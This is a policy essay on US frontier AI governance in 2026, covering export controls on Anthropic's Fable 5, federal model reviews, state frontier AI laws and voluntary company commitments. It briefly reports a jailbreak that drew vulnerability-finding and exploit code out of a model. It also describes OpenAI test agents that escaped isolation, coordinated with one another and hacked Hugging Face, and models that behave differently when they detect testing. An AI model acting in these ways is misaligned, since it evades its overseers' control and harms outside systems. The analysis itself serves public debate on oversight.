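The government has never published its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that it was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said it was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. Axios reported another grievance, that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

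Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the danger was minor. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock the model's cyber abilities broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

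Spencer Fane's lawyers describe a more worrying result, in which Amazon's researchers also got the model to write code showing how to exploit the flaws. But they add that less capable models could reproduce this result, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. Still, anyone with access to the other models could test its main claim, and the government has not publicly rebutted it. If the claim is right, removing one company's models did little to keep the capability from attackers. The improved classifier shows that the safeguards could have been better, but it also blocks more harmless requests for help with ordinary programming, the Miami Herald reported. Officials may have had classified evidence that would change this assessment, but the four House members had already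 offered to hear such evidence in a classified meeting.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls let the government restrict what American companies send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly often about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

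Lutnick cited a regulation that covers exports with an unacceptable risk of ending up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis in the public record. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including civilians from countries such as Canada. The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act.

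A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends it text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies still rely on those opinions. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power now.

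The department's best reply is that giving users access to a model is close to handing over the technology if users can extract its abilities through distillation. Distillation means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the comparison. It likens distillation to reconstructing source code from finished software, which a skilled engineer can do with effort. The export rules treat showing source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but they exempt the finished program. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use of a model into an export.

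Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. If courts agree that remote use is not an export, the government will lose the threat behind its voluntary framework.

### Gold Eagle and the reviews of new models

Next, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, and the model came out the next day. Later that month Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. By October, Curi reported, the Commerce Department had managed reviews of leading models from all three companies. By then OpenAI had complained that its own review process was not sustainable.

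The cybersecurity part of the June order produced Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon with voluntary participation from companies. Participants report flaws, and the programme checks them, decides which are most urgent, and coordinates repairs so that several teams do not scan the same software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "a wartime footing" in the White House announcement (2026).

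The 30-day review makes more sense in light of Gold Eagle. If the government sees a powerful model early, it can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in hospitals' and banks' systems before criminals have an equivalent. Neither state attorneys general nor private auditors have such a programme. However, Ropes & Gray warned that companies taking part risk having the information they share about their own vulnerabilities subpoenaed by someone suing them.

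On 4 August officials presented the framework for reviews to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. It was still secret in September. Outsiders know about it mainly from unnamed participants. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a framework that covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment where even the developer's staff might have limited access.

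The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, so a check before release matters more than it did for Fable 5, which Lutnick could switch off because it ran on Anthropic's computers. Some smaller companies that publish their weights were unhappy with the framework because they feared customers would prefer closed models with the government's implicit approval.

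### The Clayton task force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The Super Intelligence Force, as it is called, reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Besides Kupor, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the members Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The task force has 120 days for its work, which would end at the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

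Clayton has to reconcile people who disagree about whether the government should oversee AI at all. In Curi's account, Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that slower development or new regulation would reduce competition. Kupor insisted that everyone agrees with the president on the need to win, and said different agencies might each regulate part of AI. For now, the administration relies heavily on the companies to police themselves, as in September's White House accord.

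These divisions weaken Kupor's case for flexibility. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would scrap President Biden's export rule for AI, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later it used export controls to take an American model away from American customers. An executive can change its mind quickly because the facts have changed or because a different adviser has won the argument, and developers cannot tell which has happened.

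### Speed and due process

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic less than a day after Amazon's call. Congress could not have acted that quickly, and a regulator with an ordinary licensing procedure would have struggled to. Supporters can also point out that the controls ended and both models returned after 18 days, once Anthropic had improved its safeguards and CAISI had tested them. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, more than twice as long.

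The comparison is fair but incomplete. FRONTIER would also give the developer a hearing and the evidence against it, and Anthropic got neither. The company regained its models by negotiating, and the law firm HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may get a company faster and better results than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day, but if companies follow it, a judge may never review an order with weak legal backing. Meanwhile, foreign businesses learned they could lose an American model overnight, and allies lost a tool they had been using for cyber defence.

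The government's speed would also be more impressive if it had raised its concerns earlier. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The tests did not reveal Amazon's technique, and officials then had to choose between leaving the model up while they investigated and taking it down that evening.

### Secrecy, favouritism and unofficial licences

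The security agencies' access to intelligence is the best reason to give them a large part in oversight, but that access played little visible role in June. The warning came from a private company, and Kessler credited the risk assessments to CAISI, a civilian body. He also confirmed that the decision had gone through no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but "is informed" letters do not need their formal agreement. Since the main advantage of this system is the knowledge spread across the security agencies, officials ought to consult them before taking such a step.

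The rules can also be public even if the intelligence behind them is secret. Officials could classify the test questions and still publish which kinds of model they review, how long a review takes and how a developer can contest the result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and Lori Trahan wanted AI governance in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

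Without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, during a dispute over military use of its models, and the two were still in court when Lutnick sent his letter. There is no public proof that he acted out of hostility. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is harshly critical of Trump, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later also count against the idea that officials were targeting only Anthropic. But the think tank gives examples of what the arrangement would allow, perhaps without outsiders ever finding out. The White House could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a new model before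 an election and reject the Democratic one, or it could hold back one company's model while approving another from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

The administration says the reviews are voluntary, and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lutnick wrote in July that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now know the government has "tools" at its disposal to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway. Critics who agree on little else, including the Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, call the result a de facto licensing regime.

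The critics are right about how the scheme works, but a purely voluntary one would have a worse flaw, because the most reckless developer could skip it. The threat of export controls gives companies a reason to submit their models, and few of the critics want the government to have no such power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic similarly said, on the night it shut down Fable 5, that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

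## The case for oversight by the states

In June, Anthropic and many of the White House's critics asked for a fair procedure set by statute. So far only states have passed statutes on frontier AI. Officials in California, New York and Illinois argue that states should keep the main responsibility, at least until Congress acts.

### The argument for acting first

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Pritzker could believe that a federal agency would do the job better and still sign the bill, since no such agency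 exists.

Other defenders think state oversight has benefits of its own. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, gives the fullest version of this view. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can draw on. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check the disclosures. Singer and colleagues expect federal lawmakers to learn from the results.

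States also have experienced enforcers in their attorneys general, who already sue companies that mislead consumers, including chatbot makers. The frontier laws give them a similar job. To prove that a developer broke a promise published on its website, they need evidence of what the company did, which can be hard to get, but they don't have to establish how dangerous the model is.

Finally, one large state can change what companies do everywhere. When a developer publishes its safety framework to comply with California law, people in Texas can read it too. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework".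 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### How three states arrived at one template

SB 53 was California's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. In June 2025 a working group of experts produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. The tech industry lobbied against parts of the bill, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September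 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), promised that the law would build public trust without slowing innovation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the amendments she signed the following March brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois used the same definitions and thresholds and added outside audits, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

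### What the three laws require

The laws mainly require developers to publish information. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a large frontier developer must review its safety framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the model card, a document they commonly release with a new model, so the extra paperwork is slight. They may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

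Large developers must also send state officials, but not the public, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This matters because laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois, officials have to agree to it.

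California's act protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group who qualify. An engineer outside the safety team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a protected employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

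The table compares the three laws, using the texts from GovBuddy, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state; academic research exempt | Same thresholds as California |
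| What developers publish | Safety framework (large developers); report with each new model | The same, with a framework that describes precautions "in detail" | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
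| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | Similar to California, without its special rules for lawsuits |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues |
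| Rulemaking power | Only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | General power to implement the act; may add reporting and publication duties | No general power in the act; the agency recognises equivalent federal rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
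| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large developers | Large developers |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

The penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has to report a critical safety incident, but the state could not fine it under these provisions for hiding one.

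The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but the state laws leave room for federal rules. In California and New York, a developer could follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting once state officials had approved it, though New York would still want a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal system in place of its whole act if that system included independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

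### The first year under SB 53

Only California's law, SB 53, has a track record so far. When legislators passed it, they noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did so inconsistently or in too little detail. SB 53 requires them to publish these frameworks and makes the commitments in them enforceable.

The bill's design explains why it did little to improve weak frameworks such as xAI's, which Bullock criticised. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A vague framework is also legally safer than a specific one. A developer that commits to a particular test before every release can owe up to $1 million for skipping it, but a promise to take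 appropriate precautions gives the attorney general very little to enforce.

New York may do better than California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' framework duties as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York asks for a detailed description of how the developer "handles" each one. A court might ignore the difference, but New York's office can write rules and could use them to specify how much detail it expects.

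In July, a hack by AI agents exposed a bigger gap in SB 53. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards turned off, and most of them ran on a research model that the company had not released. By Narayan's account, OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

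The problem is the definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. An exception covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that the exception applies because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than provoke deception, but would still have to show that the agents deceived the company. The agents may only have used a channel that OpenAI had overlooked.

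Outsiders know little about the incidents that the law does cover. Developers submit their reports confidentially through the state's cybersecurity centre (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The public cannot get the reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised summary every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027 (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Until then, nobody outside government can tell whether companies reported many incidents or none. The act does not require the attorney general to announce investigations either, so enforcement becomes visible mainly when the state sues.

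In August, even OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November, Newsom's office published its own plans to strengthen the law in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that the proposal would give California the power to shut down AI in an emergency, set baseline safety standards, and make outside oversight mandatory. It would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

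Two think tanks with different outlooks reviewed the state laws shortly before Newsom's announcement. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey says states were right to begin with mandatory transparency because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues also see SB 53 as a first step. They want California to increase its supply of capable evaluators, make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

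Bailey's reason for supporting transparency is also a reason to be careful with baseline standards, which could go out of date as quickly as any other technical rule. Incident reporting is easier to fix. A duty to report every break-in by a model would have covered the Hugging Face hack and would not need updating each time models improved.

### What the experiment can teach

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects the idea of states as laboratories for AI policy. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York, and warned that a confusing and costly patchwork of laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China. He thinks California and New York should not dictate policy to everyone else.

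The patchwork is not very confusing so far for frontier models. Thierer was counting AI bills of every kind, and most of the work a developer does to comply with California's law will also satisfy New York's and Illinois's. But this similarity weakens the argument from experimentation, because the more closely the laws match, the less anyone can learn by comparing them.

Another problem with treating the states as laboratories is that the same few companies come under all three laws. If the Illinois audits make OpenAI more careful, its models will become safer in California as well, and a comparison of the two states will show no effect. Researchers could instead compare the companies' conduct before and after the audits begin in 2028. But New York's first summary of incidents is not due until 2028, and Illinois's not until 2029. The summaries will also be anonymised, which makes it hard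 to trace a change to a particular company.

The states can still learn a good deal about administration. California will find out whether reports written within 15 days are more useful than the hurried ones New York receives within 72 hours, and New York will find out whether an office with rulemaking power gets better frameworks from companies than one without it. Congress would need answers to such questions before it designed a federal agency. Singer and colleagues' case does not depend on states disagreeing, since even a single state law can produce new evidence.

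### Staff, expertise and classified information

None of the three responsible offices was set up to examine frontier models. Two handle emergencies, and the third supervises banks and insurers. Bullock's point that the federal government has more resources is hard to dispute, but few of those resources have reached CAISI.

Funding may be the easier problem to fix. New York and Illinois will divide the full cost of running their oversight systems among the large developers. If five developers split the cost of an office with CAISI's $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million a year, or 0.4% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. SB 53 includes no such charge and came with no appropriation of its own.

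Hiring is harder, since a state has to compete with the companies it oversees. According to the staff notes in *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while another writer has gone to Anthropic and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

States can also rely on outside experts. In Illinois, developers will pay for outside auditors, who must have technical experience with frontier model safety. The auditors must assess a company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal weaknesses that a framework with little detail would not. But developers can redact the reports, and the act guarantees state officials only the redacted version.

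Sharing information would also help. Narayan proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would need no new legislation. New York is a good place to start because its act lets the office send reports to other governmental entities at its discretion and keeps the reports exempt from disclosure. An analyst in Illinois could then study a report that New York had received, and the three states could ask a company the same questions. They could also write common standards for frameworks, though for now only New York has the rulemaking power to impose them.

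These measures don't give a state access to classified information. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 cannot require the NSA to send anything back. State officials would struggle to judge whether a model gives a foreign intelligence service a serious new weapon. But they don't need classified information to check whether a developer published its risk assessments or followed its own framework, and most of the work under current laws is of this kind.

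Under Newsom's proposal, an official deciding whether to shut down a model would have to judge the danger within hours, perhaps on evidence held in Washington. California has no testers of its own, so it would need to have qualified assessors under contract, or an arrangement with CAISI, before an emergency.

### Regulating companies beyond a state's borders

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, raise a constitutional objection. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce excessively, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. In answer to Pritzker, they argue that inaction by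 Congress gives states no authority to fill the gap with sweeping laws. In their view, proposals in California and New York risked imposing costs far outside those states, and these costs would outweigh the local benefits.

They wrote in early September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and before New York replaced its original text. The enacted laws are less vulnerable. They mostly require companies to publish and report information, and a developer can use largely the same documents in all three states. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. That covers almost every popular model, but it gives the state a local connection to cite.

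A shutdown power would be harder to defend. If California ordered a developer to cut off only users in the state, Californians would still be exposed to cyberattacks by people using the model elsewhere. An order to take the model offline nationwide would protect them better, but California would then be deciding for the other 49 states.

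## The case for self-governance by the companies

Neither state nor federal law takes most safety decisions away from the developers. Advocates of self-governance think this is broadly right. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of the technology is becoming "a panic". In September 2026 the White House made self-policing its main response to that fear, and six companies signed a voluntary accord.

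### Knowledge, speed and commercial interest

Developers have trained their models, seen them fail and built the safeguards around them. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic writes its own rules because it understands its technology better than any regulator, who is many steps behind. For example, a developer's staff already know what the tests of a model's hacking ability measure, whether the model met similar tasks in training, and which requests its safeguards already block. An official who wanted to limit that ability would first have to learn all of this.

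Companies can also act within days on what they know. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public in April, though no law required it to. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

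Caution can also be profitable. Anthropic's biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want predictable models, and Gadinis describes the company as selling trust. He contrasts it with Elon Musk's xAI, which relies heavily on advertising inside conversations and so earns more when people find its chatbot engaging, often because it is less constrained. Even a bank has only a limited interest in safety. It will drop a supplier whose model leaks its data, but it has less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger make a weapon.

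Two of the companies have unusual boards that could put safety ahead of profit. A Delaware court held in July that directors of a traditional corporation must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance it against other people's interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects most of its directors. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of shares lets OpenAI's nonprofit foundation control the board even if it sells its 26% stake. These arrangements protect directors who want to delay a dangerous model, but do not require them to delay it.

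### The White House accord

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories besides Trump as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Later lists name SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had already absorbed xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

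The original text had four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines with the president's AI task force on 3 December.

| Commitment | What the accord asks for | Deadline agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
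| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors; make sure the company fixes problems | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

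The accord's dates make it easier to check. By early January, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the auditors may start work a month before the companies must settle their minimum standards, and each company sets its own, so weak controls could pass, as they could in the Illinois audits.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. However, the accord says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

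Its chairman, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have had such a body for decades. It writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, but it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers generally must join to deal with the public. An AI version without government backing could only expel companies from a voluntary association.

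Companies also cooperate because they fear harsher government action. Sources at leading developers told Axios in May that they saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). If so, self-governance works better when the threat of regulation is credible, and a president who promises never to restrict the technology weakens that threat.

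### Would shareholders' lawsuits do a regulator's job?

Scott Kupor, who helps lead the task force, and other officials make a more ambitious argument. They believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences under securities law severe enough to rival traditional government oversight, Curi reported.

The more direct claim is for fraud under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against misleading investors. Shareholders must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Suppose a developer tells investors that its controls are working although its auditor has warned that they miss a third of internal use. A model then escapes through that gap and the share price falls by 20%. Anyone who bought shares between the statement and the escape could sue, and the audit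 report would help prove that the company knew. Without the audit, executives might plausibly deny knowing about the gap.

Anthropic became exposed to such claims when it sold shares to the public in November. People who buy in a public offering can also sue over a serious misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) counts more than a dozen AI-related class actions a year, up from a handful, though these involve many kinds of business.

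The other route is a claim against the directors, known as a Caremark claim after a Delaware case. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to legal and other central risks, and must not ignore clear warnings in bad faith. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) says that directors need their own structure for monitoring a mission-critical risk, and that a 2023 ruling extended liability to corporate officers. Stockholders can demand board records to support their case. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* points out that the same records can expose or protect a company in a fraud suit. The accord would add to those records, because the auditors and internal teams would report to a board committee.

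However, a recent ruling about Boeing suggests that the committee would often protect the directors. In 2024 a panel blew off one of the company's airliners in flight, a few years after two crashes killed hundreds of people. Regulators then found 97 alleged breaches of the rules. Stockholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their case on 14 August 2026. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that Boeing's directors had two committees watching safety and discussed it at every regular meeting. Repeated reports of problems could therefore show that the system was working, and the court treated the board's response to them as a business decision. An AI company's directors could likewise read an auditor's warnings every quarter, decide to carry on, and probably escape liability unless they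 knowingly broke the law.

Arlen (2025) explains in *Directors’ Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company’s Cybersecurity* that Caremark claims over poor cybersecurity have failed because they require a legal violation. Poor security usually isn't a violation, though a materially misleading statement to customers can be. A large AI developer could also commit a violation by breaking its published safety framework, which California's SB 53 now makes unlawful. The officials' alternative to regulation therefore works better where a state has already passed such a law.

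Shareholder suits can involve larger sums than the states' fines. Meta's stockholders brought an $8 billion oversight claim that went to trial in July 2025, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog. But it was perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim against a public company director. Fraud suits are uncertain too. The one against Boeing over its safety statements survived a motion to dismiss, but this August an appeals court overturned the order that let investors sue as a class, because the investors had no sound way to calculate their losses.

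More fundamentally, these claims compensate investors or the company, not the people a model has hurt. If a model helped someone kill a hundred people and the share price recovered within a week, shareholders would have little to claim. A company can also protect itself by disclosing risks to investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Investors should know this, but the disclosure reduces Anthropic's legal risk without fixing either problem.

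Victims can sue under other laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime statute and reject the defence that the agents acted autonomously. A win would give developers a more direct reason to prevent such attacks than a shareholder suit could.

Legal risk may also make companies promise less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. SB 53 already gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, and this advice gives them another.

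### The record since 2023

AI companies have been making voluntary safety promises for more than three years. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. That September Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety tests to capability thresholds. Gadinis notes that two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

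*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments, based on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measures how far outsiders could verify the promises. The lack of verifiable information is still a serious failing when the public is expected to trust the companies' word.

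Most leading developers had published safety frameworks by the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then, missed its own deadline in May 2025 and finished the document that August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied.

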